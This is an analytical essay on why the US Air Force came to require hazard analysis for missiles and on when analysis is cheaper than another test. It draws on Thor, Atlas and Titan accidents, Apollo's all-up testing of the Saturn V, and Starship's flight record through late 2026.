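Competition with Jupiter, as well as with the Soviet Union, put pressure on Thor's schedule. In August 1957 Time reported that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had ordered a three-man committee to merge Thor and Jupiter into a single missile. The next month the Air Force began a "crash" series of Thor launches, subject only to safety and a reasonable chance of a maximum-range flight. For the last launch, engineers removed 4,369 pounds from the missile, and it flew 2,400 miles. The timing suggests that the Air Force wanted an impressive flight while the committee was deciding, although the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, three weeks before that flight. The committee could not agree, and the Defense Department put both missiles into production.

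Schedule pressure pushed the Air Force toward flying first several times. Because of it, evaluators marked down the company that wanted captive tests, the first flight was moved up, and in 1958 the missile division kept launching with pumps it had already decided to improve. The 1955 policy remained in force throughout, so the high price of a missile led to a rule in favour of ground testing but did not ensure that the program followed it.

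The Army was also under pressure but still tested its missiles on the ground first. This took little time or money, because the Army had a stand at Huntsville and needed to fire each missile for only about half a minute before shipping it. For Thor in early 1957, testing on the ground first meant waiting a year for a stand.

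## Was it cost that led the US Air Force to require hazard analysis?

The Air Force wrote its 1955 policy on captive tests to avoid wasting missiles in flight. A contractor could follow that policy without asking whether a missile might poison the people fuelling it or launch without an order. The Air Force first required contractors to search for such dangers in April 1962, when its Ballistic Systems Division published Exhibit 62-41, a specification for "system safety engineering". System safety combines hazard analysis with management rules to make sure someone acts on the results.

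### What contractors had to do

According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the exhibit covered only ballistic missiles, from the first design through installation and checkout. A contractor had to write a safety plan and submit its methods for the Air Force's approval. Its engineers then had to analyse the design, list specific hazards and grade each one from "safe" to "catastrophic". They also had to run tests to validate the design's safety.

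The exhibit ranked the possible remedies. Engineers first had to try to design for the least hazard. If that was not enough, they could add a safety device, then a warning device, and finally a special procedure for the crew. Other design requirements could still take priority over safety. In the autumn of 1962 the director of the Minuteman program made system safety a contract deliverable, so the contractor had to deliver this work to the Air Force just as it had to deliver hardware.

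In September 1963 the Air Force replaced the exhibit with a broader specification, MIL-S-38130, which also covered aircraft, spacecraft and electronic systems. Contractors now had to analyse how parts could fail, how subsystems affected one another and how people would operate the system. A revision in June 1966 also required a broad study of hazards early in the concept phase, and extended the rules to work to modernise existing systems.

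The Defense Department issued MIL-STD-882 for all the services in July 1969. The standard applied from the first concept through production and operation, according to the catalogue entry for NPFC's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1969). Contractors had to do a preliminary hazard analysis while the design was still a concept and update their safety work in each later phase.

### A hazard analysis of propellant loading

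Four months after the standard appeared, Ericson (1969), a Boeing engineer, explained how to do the first step. His *System Safety Analytical Technology Preliminary Hazard Analysis* tells engineers to divide the system into small sections and look in each for hazardous elements, meaning anything whose presence puts people, equipment or the mission at risk. They can find these with checklists, past experience, judgment and intuition.

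The engineers then work forward from each element to a possible accident. One event, such as a leak, turns the element into a hazardous condition, and a second, such as a spark, turns that condition into an accident. They grade the accident's effect, choose measures to prevent it, and later record whether the designers adopted each measure and whether it worked.

Ericson's checklist of hazardous operations includes loading propellant. A short analysis of that operation might contain the two entries below, one for a missile that burns kerosene with liquid oxygen and one for a missile that uses hydrazine, a toxic fuel. The second entry adapts one of Ericson's examples.

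| Hazard | Cause | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid oxygen escapes near fuel or grease | A coupling leaks, then a motor or static charge makes a spark | Explosion that could destroy the missile and its silo and kill the crew (catastrophic) | Route oxygen and fuel lines separately; fit an automatic shut-off valve; install an oxygen alarm; keep people out of the silo during loading |
| Hydrazine vapour reaches people | A seal fails, or a worker opens a line that still contains fuel | Poisoning, possibly fatal, with no damage to the missile (critical or catastrophic) | Use fewer joints and better seals; fit valves that close when a line is opened; install a vapour alarm; require protective suits |

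Each list of controls follows the exhibit's order, from design changes to procedures. A contractor that cared only about avoiding missile losses would have good reason to make the first entry but little reason to make the second.

### The reasons people gave at the time

Gordon (1964), in *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems*, wrote that the need to include safety in contracts had "become apparent from costly missile mishap experience". This was only two years after the exhibit, so it is good evidence that engineers of the time connected the new rules with expensive losses. But "mishap" covers accidents in storage, fuelling and maintenance as well as failed test flights.

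The stated aims of the rules are less informative. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the aims of the 1962 exhibit were to prevent mishaps, define safety requirements, control hazards and avoid duplicate analyses. The 1966 revision added reducing injuries and "monetary losses", and protecting the public became a stated aim in 1969. The Air Force was surely concerned about injuries in 1962, so it may also have been concerned about money without listing it.

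RAND (1962) circulated an article, prepared with the Air Force's safety office, on how missiles differed from aircraft. A crew prepares a missile and then leaves it ready until it is needed, when every component has to work the first time. Missiles also contain more explosive energy. Both points concern missiles in service, where a fault may go unnoticed for years with a crew nearby.

Ericson did argue that starting early would avoid very costly design changes late in a program. That reason applies to any complicated product, including one that is cheap to test.

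The Air Force Safety Agency made the fullest economic case decades later, in 2000, when it argued that it was "too expensive not to have a system safety program". Its figures came from aircraft already in service. By a conservative estimate, the Navy's F-14 fighter needed at least $110 million of safety changes between 1973 and 1982, while the contractor's share of the F-14 safety program cost about $5 million over ten years. These figures support using hazard analysis to avoid accidents and modifications. They do not show that expensive tests led to the requirement, because an F-14, unlike a missile, normally came back from a test flight.

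### Explosions in the silos

The best-known explanation begins with accidents to missiles already in service. The Atlas F was the version of the Atlas missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos. Leveson (2013) recounts in *An Introduction to System Safety* that four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during operational tests, within 18 months of becoming operational.

Leveson explains that each engineer on the early missiles was responsible for the reliability of a particular component, so many problems between components went unnoticed. The Air Force had typically blamed pilots for aircraft accidents, but it could not do that with missiles. Investigators traced a large share of the early losses to faults in design, operations and management. Leveson says system safety developed as a result.

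The four explosions on the ground were expensive and may have destroyed nearly as much value as several years of failed launches. Each protected Atlas site cost an estimated $16 million, so four would have cost $64 million, compared with about $72 million for the 38 missiles lost in failed launches. This comparison is rough because the Atlas F silos were a different design from the sites in the estimate, and an explosion might have left some equipment usable.

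But the four silo explosions could not have caused the Air Force to publish its exhibit, so the simplest version of this explanation is wrong. The exhibit came out in April 1962, the Atlas F entered service that autumn, and the silos exploded between June 1963 and May 1964.

Earlier accidents may have contributed. In December 1960, for instance, a Titan exploded at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when an elevator failed while lowering the fuelled missile into a test silo. However, the Air Force's missile division had already opened a system safety office that July. The Atlas F explosions better explain why the Air Force kept and strengthened the requirement. They may also have been among the mishaps Gordon had in mind in 1964.

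The deadliest accident of the period came later still, in August 1965, when a fire in a Titan II silo in Arkansas killed 53 workers who were modifying the silo, which was already in service. Time's *Disasters Toll of a Titan* reported that the most likely theory was a spark from a diesel generator that had somehow switched on while pipe fitters were working on the hydraulic system. Ten months later, the Air Force extended its safety specification to cover modernisation. The fire may have prompted that change, but the timing alone does not prove it.

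The construction company's insurer expected to pay the survivors a little over $1 million, while a production Atlas cost $1.9 million. Excluding the cost of suspending work at other Titan II sites, the fire may therefore have cost less than one failed launch. A program that judged accidents only by cost would have had more reason to prevent the failed launch than the fire.

### Warheads and unintended launches

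Nuclear warheads gave the Air Force a reason for hazard analysis that did not depend on the price of a missile. An accidental launch could kill a great many people or start a war. It could happen even if every engine and guidance part worked perfectly, so making the missile more reliable would not prevent it.

The Air Force was studying this danger before it published the exhibit. *Appendix 6.1 Fletcher Committee Report Redacted* (2016) lists papers from a study group on Minuteman's safety and flexibility. The group's terms of reference date from 26 July 1961. On 14 August, the program's associate director sent Boeing a technical directive on protection against unauthorised launch. By the end of August, Space Technology Laboratories, which had taken over Ramo-Wooldridge's work as engineering adviser, had a preliminary study on improving protection against inadvertent launch.

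In September 1962, Bell Telephone Laboratories completed a two-volume safety study of the launch controls. Work on Minuteman also encouraged the development of fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. The method suits accidental launches because engineers can use it to study an event that has never happened, whereas under fly-fix-fly they would have had to wait for the first accidental launch.

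These dates make warheads a more plausible cause of the first requirement than the Atlas F explosions, but they do not prove that the launch study led to the exhibit, which also covered ordinary hazards to workers and equipment. Warheads also cannot explain why the Air Force extended the rules in 1963 to spacecraft and electronic systems that had no warheads.

Concern for crews had prompted similar work earlier. The Air Force Safety Agency dates the first quantitative system safety analysis to 1958, for the X-20, a planned space glider with a pilot aboard. It says the analysis was done because emergencies, rescue and survival were unusually difficult on such a vehicle.

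### Congress and failed flights

Congress was also pressing the Air Force about its missiles by 1960, when GAO delivered its critical report. Johnson describes Congress as disliking unpredictable costs and spectacular failures.

General Schriever had sped up the missile programs by designing, testing and producing missiles at the same time, an approach called concurrency. In the foreword to Johnson's *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation, 1945–1965* (2002), the Air Force historian Richard Hallion writes that Schriever's management bypassed some necessary checks, which led to failed flight tests and cost overruns.

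In Johnson's account, the Air Force responded to the failures mainly with configuration control, in which managers keep an exact record of the design and must approve every change to it. This would have been useful at Cape Canaveral, where workers were making hundreds of modifications to each Thor. Other measures included more demanding component tests and quality inspectors who could report problems without going through the contractor's managers.

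These measures made missiles more likely to work and programs easier to control. Johnson concludes that the Air Force and other organisations learned that spending more to ensure success cost less than failure. This strongly supports the idea that expensive tests encourage prior analysis. But engineers could take all these measures without looking for ways a working missile might hurt people. Congressional pressure probably made it easier to add safety plans and progress reports to contracts, since contractors were already getting used to closer supervision. That pressure does not explain why the plans had to include hazard analysis.

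### How much the price of a test explains

The cost argument was first made seven years before the exhibit appeared, and missiles had not clearly become more expensive in the meantime. If the cost of a test were the main reason for hazard analysis, the Air Force would probably have required it much sooner.

The delay does not settle the question, because the Air Force could be slow to act on its own conclusions. It took three years to give Thor the captive tests that its own policy called for. But in 1955 the commander's remedy for expensive flights was to test the missile on the ground, and he could have kept asking for better ground tests without ever requiring a hazard analysis. By 1962, crews were living and working beside fuelled and armed missiles, which few people had done in 1955.

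The Air Force extended the new rules to aircraft within 18 months, in 1963, which is further evidence that the price of a test was not the main cause. Aircraft survive most test flights, so if it had been, they should have been among the last systems covered. The Naval Aviation Safety Center was also among the first to promote a version for aircraft that all the services could use. The idea came partly from aviation. In 1946 the engineer William Stieglitz had argued that safety "must be designed and built into airplanes", as performance was.

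The cost of tests probably contributed indirectly. Leveson points out that missile developers kept introducing new technology with few opportunities to test it. Those opportunities were few partly because missiles were expensive. This made trial and error less useful for finding hazards, so engineers who already had reason to worry about an explosion or an accidental launch needed another method.

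The cost of a lost trial therefore explains the captive tests and much of the work on reliability, but probably only a small part of the decision to require hazard analysis. The cost of accidents in service explains more of that decision, and Gordon's remark is direct evidence of this from the period. The 1961 papers are equally early evidence of concern about accidental launches. The claim that the Atlas F explosions gave rise to system safety rests on accounts written decades later, and the first requirement came before the explosions.

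## When is analysis cheaper than another test?

The Air Force's 1955 policy on captive tests rested partly on the argument that test stands could cost far less than the missiles they saved. In 1960 GAO made the same argument about Thor, writing that the program would have avoided costs "far in excess" of what the stands cost if the Air Force had built them promptly. The published figures are enough for a rough check of that claim.

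Prior analysis pays for itself if it costs less than the losses it prevents. The expected number of losses prevented is the number of planned trials multiplied by the drop in the chance of losing each one, so analysis is worth buying when:

cost of analysis < planned trials × drop in the chance of loss × cost of a lost trial

Suppose a developer plans 20 trials and loses $1 million each time one fails. An analysis that lowered each trial's chance of failure from 30 to 20 percent would prevent two failures on average, so it would be worth up to $2 million.

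A test flight uses up a missile whether it succeeds or fails, so the missile's price counts as a loss from failure only because engineers usually have to repeat a failed flight with another missile. The loss is smaller if the failure taught them something they would otherwise have needed an extra flight to learn.

### Would Thor's test stands have paid for themselves?

Thor's captive test stands in California cost about $4.3 million. The Air Force approved $1.3 million for equipment, and Douglas complained that its own share had reached $3 million, twice what it had estimated when it won the contract. The total excludes propellant and wages for each firing.

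The Air Force lost seven of the first 14 Thors outright. At $0.7 million each, they cost $4.9 million, slightly more than the stands. Faulty range equipment caused one of the losses, and the other six missiles cost $4.2 million. Even if captive tests had prevented all six of those losses, the savings on missiles alone would not quite have covered the cost of the stands over those 14 flights.

The stands are easier to justify if the cost of a lost trial includes preparing and launching the missile, which brings it to about $1.2 million, and easier still over the 47 flights that Douglas originally planned. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of loss would have had to fall to recover the cost of the stands. The last column is for stands near Sacramento that a losing bidder proposed to build for $14 million.

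| Flights | Cost of a lost trial | Drop needed to recover $4.3 million | Drop needed to recover $14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $0.7 million | 44 points | Impossible |
| 14 | $1.2 million | 26 points | 83 points |
| 47 | $0.7 million | 13 points | 43 points |
| 47 | $1.2 million | 8 points | 25 points |

The Air Force lost 43 percent of its first 14 Thors to causes other than the range equipment, while the Army lost 25 percent of its Jupiters over the same period. If captive testing explained the whole 18-point difference, a generous assumption given the Army's head start, and the difference had lasted for 47 flights, the test stands would have prevented about eight losses and saved $10 million.

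However, Thor's failure rate later fell. If the 18-point advantage had lasted for 20 flights and then disappeared, the stands would have roughly broken even. So they were probably a reasonable purchase, but missile and launch costs alone don't support GAO's "far in excess", and certainly don't support spending $14 million.

### Adding the cost of delay

Delay affects both sides of the comparison, because a program can lose time to failures and also to the analysis meant to prevent them. The fuller rule is:

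cost of analysis + cost of waiting for it < planned trials × drop in the chance of loss × (cost of a lost trial + cost of the delay it causes)

The two explosions of 1957 left one of Thor's three launch stands empty for about five months in all. That was equivalent to stopping the whole launch operation for a little under two months, which would have cost about $1.1 million at $650,000 a month. If captive tests had prevented both explosions, the savings from avoiding this downtime would have covered a quarter of the cost of the test stands.

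Waiting for the test stands would have cost more than that. At the same monthly rate, holding Thor back from January 1957 to July, as originally planned, would have cost $3.9 million. Holding it back 16 months, until the first full-length captive test, would have cost $10.4 million, about as much as the highest estimate of what captive testing could have saved. These sums are too high if Douglas could have hired its launch crew later. They also exclude the military value of the lost time.

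As delay becomes more expensive, the price of the missile matters less. If a month's delay to Thor had wasted 5 percent of the Air Force's monthly spending on ballistic missiles, that month would have cost nearly twice as much as the test stands. Developers in that position can almost ignore the cost of missiles and stands. They need to know whether the analysis will take fewer months than the failures it prevents would.

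The Army already had a test stand, so captive tests were cheap and quick enough to be worth doing even if they prevented very few failures.

The Air Force's decision not to refit its turbopumps in the spring of 1958 is harder to defend in these terms. When it finally sent the pumps back, the factory spent an average of ten days on each of the first three that arrived without their engines. Most Thors were at Cape Canaveral for much longer than that before they flew. An official of the manufacturer also told GAO that a shortage of factory capacity was not why the repairs were put off.

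### How many tests are worth running?

So far the number of trials has been fixed, but a developer can also run fewer trials when each one costs more. That weakens the case for analysis, because the developer has fewer trials over which to recover its cost. *Sequential Testing in Product Development* (Thomke and Bell, 2001) offers a way to estimate how far the number should fall.

In one model of testing, developers test a design to find problems before they become more expensive to correct. In a simple form of the model, the best number of tests is the square root of the ratio of the avoidable cost to the cost of one test. The avoidable cost is roughly what the developer stands to lose by finding problems late.

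The square root comes from balancing the cost of testing against the cost of finding problems late. Running *n* tests at *c* each costs *nc*. Doubling the number of tests halves the time a problem goes unnoticed, so late discovery costs *K*/*n*, where *K* is the avoidable cost. The total, *nc* + *K*/*n*, is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens when *n* = √(*K*/*c*).

The table shows what happens to a developer with an avoidable cost of $10 million when the price of a test rises a hundredfold.

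| | Test costs $1,000 | Test costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of tests | 100 | 10 |
| Spending on tests | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Cost of finding problems late | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Value of an analysis that removes three quarters of the avoidable cost | $100,000 | $1 million |

The developer now runs a tenth as many tests, spends ten times as much on them in total, and still finds problems later than before. The same analysis is now worth ten times as much. The break-even rule gives the same result, because each loss costs a hundred times as much but there are a tenth as many trials, so the saving is ten times as large. More expensive tests should therefore encourage analysis, but the incentive grows much more slowly than the price of a test.

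Thor's planned 47 flights do not fit this model well. The original estimate for a missile and its launch was about $840,000. At that price, 47 flights would have been the best number only if the avoidable cost was about $1.9 billion, nearly a year's spending on all the Air Force's ballistic missiles. The planners may have had other reasons for wanting so many flights, such as measuring the missile's reliability.

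Thomke and Bell also find that the best kind of test depends on how much the tests overlap. If each one is a more refined version of the last, a developer should pay for a few realistic tests. If they find different problems, a larger number of cruder tests may be better. Missile engineers had good reason to use several kinds of ground test, since the altitude chamber at Huntsville exposed a turbopump fault that the captive firings had missed.

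When delays are expensive, a developer may do better to run tests side by side. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) models a designer who has to find the best of several designs. Testing them all at once is faster but wastes more tests, because a designer who tests one at a time can stop as soon as the right one turns up.

With ten candidates, the designer should test them one by one if a test costs more than 5.5 times as much as the delay from one round of testing, and all at once if the delay costs at least ten times as much as a test. Between those ratios, testing in batches is best. So a developer who is short of time may sensibly buy more hardware and learn less from each piece, even when the hardware is expensive.

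Analysing for too long can be a mistake when prototypes are cheap. INFORMS's *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998) describes Thomke's study of companies that design integrated circuits. Thomke concluded that developers could save millions of dollars by switching between computer simulation and quickly built prototypes at the right point, and that they sometimes gain from getting the first prototype wrong.

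### What a run of successes can prove

Developers also run tests to show how reliable a finished design is. If a missile works on a fraction *R* of its flights, the chance that it works *n* times in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. To show a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, engineers need a run of successes so long that a less reliable missile would have had a chance of less than 1 − *C* of achieving it. With no failures allowed, the number of flights is:

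*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

Jose (2023) calls this the success run theorem and describes it as one of the most common ways to justify a sample size. The table applies it to missiles at 90 percent confidence, using the price of a production Atlas and a rate of one launch a month.

| Reliability | Flights without a failure | Cost of the missiles | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 22 | $42 million | Nearly 2 years |
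| 95 percent | 45 | $86 million | Nearly 4 years |
| 99 percent | 230 | $437 million | About 19 years |

A single failure raises the first figure from 22 flights to 38.

The formula also assumes that every flight tests the same missile design. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that this kind of inference requires the system and the way people use it to stay the same. Under fly-fix-fly, engineers change the design after each failure, so strictly they should restart the count each time. Thor's 47 planned flights would have been just enough to show 95 percent reliability, but only if Douglas had stopped modifying the missile and every flight had succeeded. Engineers may have good reason to believe that a corrected missile is better than the old one, but that reason comes from understanding the fault.

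The number of successful flights needed also depends greatly on the required confidence. According to NASA (2023), rockets in the agency's lowest-risk category have a demonstrated reliability of 95 percent, and those in the middle category 89 percent. Demonstrating 95 percent reliability takes 45 straight successes at 90 percent confidence, but only 14 at 50 percent confidence. NASA looks at a rocket's design, testing and management as well as its flight history before certifying it.

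The same limit applies when tests are cheap. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability as measured by deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their result that a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatal failure to show with 95 percent confidence that its car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

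A mile of test driving costs little and rarely destroys the car, but Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety. Developers may therefore need prior analysis regardless of what each test costs, because the failures they must rule out are very rare.

### Faults that analysis misses

Even when a trial is expensive, analysis is worthwhile only if it can find the faults. Calculation was little help with unstable combustion, so rocket engineers had to experiment. Johnson describes how the developers of the Saturn rocket engines set off small bombs in the exhaust to see whether an engine would recover. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory needed years of experiments with solid-fuel rockets to find that a star-shaped design burned steadily.

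The engineers could do these experiments on the ground instead of losing rockets in flight. But the experiments were only partial tests, and spending more on calculation would have achieved little. Prediction is more useful when small trials behave like large ones, as AI developers assume when they fit scaling laws.

Other faults appear only in conditions that engineers cannot reproduce on the ground. A chamber could imitate the vacuum and temperatures of space, but not weightlessness. Johnson writes that the most likely cause of failure in Ranger 3, an uncrewed Moon probe, was a floating metal particle that connected two wires. On Earth a loose particle would have settled at the bottom of the spacecraft. Engineers later protected against such particles by coating exposed connectors and assembling spacecraft in clean rooms, without having to predict where the particles would float.

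Sometimes the people who could find a fault lack the information they need. In the 1960s several European countries built separate parts of a rocket called Europa I. The British first stage passed its tests, but every flight that tried to combine the stages failed, and by July 1969 there had been four failures in a row. The organisation in charge had trouble fitting the stages together because its member countries shared as little data as they could, to protect their own technology. The high cost of the flights did not persuade them to share more.

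### When someone else bears the loss

The break-even rule counts total costs and savings, regardless of who pays. For Thor, Douglas was supposed to pay much of the cost of the test stands, while the Air Force paid for the missiles that the stands might save. Douglas therefore faced a large cost and almost no direct saving.

This affected even small sums. The Air Force offered to buy the $252,530 of disputed equipment if Douglas would take it over at a reduced price when the contract ended. After six years Douglas would have owed 20 percent of the original cost, about $50,000, or a fourteenth of the price of a Thor. Douglas refused, partly because it had no assurance that the contract would last six years.

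Douglas also lost little when the flight tests went over budget. The Air Force paid its costs plus a fixed fee of 6.5 percent of the estimate. When they negotiated funding for the remaining launches, the Air Force classed $1.25 million as an overrun, for work that Douglas should already have done. It paid that amount anyway and withheld only the $81,250 fee. Douglas had a reputation to protect and wanted more contracts, but it had little immediate financial reason to avoid wasting missiles, however much they cost.

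When NASA buys a launch from a private company, a rocket failure can destroy a spacecraft worth far more than the rocket, so NASA has reason to check the company's work. It allows its highest-priority missions, such as the James Webb Space Telescope, to fly only on rockets in the lowest-risk category. Missions that can tolerate more risk, including many small satellites, may fly on a new rocket, and NASA accepts less oversight of those launches in return for a lower price.

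This roughly matches the break-even rule, although NASA classifies missions by priority and complexity as well as by the risk it will accept. NASA may accept a high risk that a small satellite sharing a rocket with a more important mission will not work, but the satellite must not be able to interfere with the main spacecraft.

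## Why did Apollo cut its test flights while SpaceX still loses rockets?

NASA flew the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, only twice before putting a crew on it. SpaceX launched Starship, an even larger rocket that it is still developing, 15 times without a crew between April 2023 and November 2026, and lost many of the vehicles. Both rockets were expensive, so the price of a test cannot fully explain how many test flights a developer makes.

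A Saturn V cost about $110 million to build around 1970, or roughly $900 million in today's dollars. Preparing and launching it brought the total to about $185 million in 1970 dollars, not counting the spacecraft. Without adjusting for inflation, one Saturn V cost as much as nearly 60 production Atlases.

### Flying every stage at once

Wernher von Braun, who ran the NASA center that developed the Saturn V, expected to test it one stage at a time. His team had begun testing the smaller Saturn I by flying a live first stage with ballast in place of a working second stage. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, he recalled that older rocket engineers had learned from hard experience to make no more than one major change between flights. If a flight with one new stage fails, engineers know roughly where to look for the cause.

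Von Braun thought NASA would need at least ten uncrewed Saturn V flights before anyone dared to put a crew on one. He pointed out that even ten was far fewer than the Redstones, Atlases and Titans that had flown before astronauts rode them. Under that plan, the first Moon landing might have come on the seventeenth flight, with three rockets left in reserve.

George Mueller took charge of NASA's human spaceflight program in September 1963 and dropped this approach within two months. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), he told the directors of NASA's three human spaceflight centers that he wanted "all-up" flights as early as possible. In all-up testing, every stage is live and in its final form from the first test flight. The first Saturn V would also carry a complete spacecraft, which would re-enter the atmosphere as fast as one returning from the Moon.

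Under the memo, planners were to allow for a crew after two successful flights. But the official schedule put the first crew on the seventh Saturn V, because Mueller wanted a schedule that NASA had a good chance of beating.

His memo refers to "schedule and budget reviews" but does not mention the price of a Saturn V. Nearly fifty years later, he gave the schedule as his first reason, telling Klesius (2011), in *A&S Interview*, that there "wasn't any other way" to finish on time. He added that stage-by-stage testing means designing a new vehicle for each added stage, and that an all-up flight might provide all the necessary data on the first attempt instead of after three, four or five launches.

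Suppose each of three new stages has a 90 percent chance of working. On an all-up first flight, engineers have an 81 percent chance of getting to try the third stage. If they add one stage per flight, they cannot try it until the third flight at the earliest. But if the first stage fails on an all-up flight, the failure also destroys two real upper stages, whereas a first-stage test would lose only cheap ballast in their place.

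Mueller had seen this done with the Minuteman missile. He came to NASA from Space Technology Laboratories, the Air Force's engineering adviser. The Air Force had flown the first Minuteman with all three stages live in February 1961. That flight succeeded, but a Minuteman exploded that August in the first attempt to launch one from a silo. Minuteman was a limited precedent for the Saturn V because it burned solid fuel and its first full-scale development missile cost about a thirtieth as much as a Saturn V.

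Von Braun thought the idea sounded reckless, but a problem with the ballast helped change his mind. The Saturn V's upper stages burned liquid hydrogen, which takes up about fourteen times as much space as the same weight of water. A rocket with water ballast would have been much shorter than the real one, and would have bent and moved through the air differently. Engineers could have filled full-size ballast tanks with liquid hydrogen instead, but then they might as well have burned it and tested the upper stages too.

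All-up testing probably saved more money by shortening the program than by using fewer rockets. NASA made eight fewer uncrewed flights than von Braun had expected, which saved about $900 million worth of rockets. Eight more flights would have taken 16 months at the rate in Mueller's schedule, one launch every two months. NASA was spending more than $2 billion a year on Apollo in the late 1960s, so the delay would have cost as much as the rockets if even a third of that spending had continued.

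The extra flights would also have made NASA miss President Kennedy's deadline for landing on the Moon by the end of 1969. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967. At the same rate, the seventeenth would have flown in July 1970.

### Ground tests in place of flights

NASA and its contractors tested the Saturn V extensively on the ground before its first launch. In Alabama they built a stand that could hold down the first stage while its five engines fired together, producing 7.5 million pounds of thrust. The noise could break nearby windows, so crews had to wait for suitable weather. Contractors also test-fired the upper stages, and NASA required every stage to pass a firing before it flew.

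Other equipment let engineers rehearse a flight without burning fuel. One simulator calculated how the guidance system would respond if the rocket crossed a high-altitude jet stream or lost one of the second stage's five engines. Another connected the rocket's major systems to replica tanks that engineers could fill, drain and pressurise.

Von Braun's team also set reliability targets for individual parts. They worked out the vibration, temperature, pressure and other conditions each part would face, then tested it under somewhat worse ones. They gave each part a reliability figure, such as 0.9999998, and multiplied the figures for all the parts to get the reliability of the rocket, which had to stay above 99 percent.

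That target was demanding. A rocket with 50,000 essential parts, each with a reliability of 0.9999998, would just reach 99 percent. The Saturn V had about three million parts. With the same reliability per part, it would have worked only 55 percent of the time if any single failure could have ruined the flight. Engineers therefore fitted spares for some parts, so that the flight could continue if one failed.

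The figures for the parts must also have rested partly on assumptions. Engineers would have had to run a part more than 11 million times without a failure to demonstrate a reliability of 0.9999998 at 90 percent confidence by testing alone.

Von Braun's ten flights could not have demonstrated 99 percent reliability either. Ten successes in a row would have shown, at 90 percent confidence, only that the rocket worked at least 79 percent of the time, compared with at least 32 percent for two successes. Few people would send a crew to the Moon on a rocket with only 79 percent reliability demonstrated. Under either plan, NASA had to get most of its confidence from understanding the rocket and testing its parts.

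### What went wrong on Apollo 6

The first Saturn V flight, Apollo 4, went well. The second, Apollo 6, flew in April 1968 and had several serious faults. About two minutes after launch, the first stage began to shake lengthwise, which engineers call pogo, because pressure changes in the propellant lines and the rocket's movement were reinforcing each other. Pieces also fell off the panels that joined the spacecraft to the rocket.

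Two of the second stage's five engines then stopped early. One had a broken fuel line to its igniter. The other worked, but technicians had crossed some wires, so the computer's command to close a valve on the failed engine closed one on the working engine instead. Later the third stage's engine failed to restart in orbit, which would have prevented a crew from leaving for the Moon.

Engineers traced the engine failures to igniter fuel lines that had passed their ground tests. Each line had a flexible section called a bellows. On the ground, the very cold fuel made air condense and freeze around the bellows, and this frozen layer protected it from vibration. The lines broke when engineers ran them in a vacuum chamber, where there was no air to freeze. The engineers replaced the bellows with bends in the pipe.

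To reduce the shaking, engineers put helium into cavities in the first stage's oxygen lines as a shock absorber and tested the fix in ground firings. They also added cork and vent holes to the panels. The vacuum tests on the igniter lines resembled those the Army had run on Jupiter's turbopumps a decade earlier.

NASA put astronauts on the repaired Saturn V without first testing it uncrewed. The rocket's third flight carried the three astronauts of Apollo 8 to the Moon in December 1968. Mueller's memo had called for two successful flights before a crewed one, and Apollo 6 was at best a partial success. Mueller told Klesius that he had spent about four months that summer looking at "every possible way" Apollo 8 could fail. The rocket worked, but the pogo problem continued, and in April 1970 it caused the centre engine of Apollo 13's second stage to shut down two minutes early.

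The Soviet Union also flew its Moon rocket, the N1, with live upper stages from the start, but it did far less ground testing. The N1's first stage had 30 engines, and its designers never built a stand to fire them all together, partly to save time and money. They also couldn't test each engine before flying it, because some of its valves worked only once, so they fired samples from each batch and installed the rest. All four N1s failed between 1969 and 1972, before the first stage had finished burning. The second fell back and destroyed its launch pad, and the next did not fly for almost two years. The N1 had other problems, including less money than Apollo, but its record suggests that all-up testing succeeded for the Saturn V largely because of the work done on the ground.

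### Starship's first fifteen flights

Starship consists of a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called the ship. SpaceX intends to reuse both by catching them with mechanical arms on the launch tower. From 2019 to 2021, it flew ship prototypes without the booster, first on short hops and then to about 10 kilometres. Five prototypes made the higher flights, and only one survived. These partial tests were cheaper than flying a complete Starship, and used at most three engines instead of 39.

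The complete rocket first flew in April 2023. Of its 15 launches through November 2026, ten got the ship at least onto or close to its planned path, and five failed. Each launch used a booster and a ship, but two boosters flew twice, so SpaceX flew 28 vehicles in all. The table shows how each vehicle ended its last flight.

| | Boosters | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in a failure | 6 | 6 |
| Controlled splashdown | 6 | 8 |
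| Caught by the tower | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 15 |

About half the lost vehicles came down under control at sea. SpaceX had never planned to recover most of these, just as NASA threw away all three stages of every Saturn V. Starship has put its payload on the right path more often than you would guess from the number of lost vehicles, and it has done so on all six launches since August 2025.

On the fifteenth Starship flight, on 13 November 2026, SpaceX planned for the first time to catch both the booster and the ship. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reported that the booster diverted and splashed down in the Gulf of Mexico, while the ship reached orbit and released 26 satellites. PBS News' *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) reported that the booster exploded. SpaceX blamed a guidance problem for the missed catch,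 according to *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch* (2026). The tower caught the ship the next day, the first time SpaceX had recovered one from orbit.

SpaceX also lost vehicles on the ground, where testing is a cheap way to find faults only if the vehicle survives. In June 2025 a ship exploded while crews were preparing to test its engines, which delayed the tenth flight by about two months. Later that year a ground test damaged the booster meant for the twelfth flight so badly that SpaceX scrapped it.

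### What a Starship costs

SpaceX does not publish the cost of a Starship. The trade publication Payload estimated in 2024 that a complete one cost about $90 million to build. The estimate is for an earlier version, so the current cost could be quite different.

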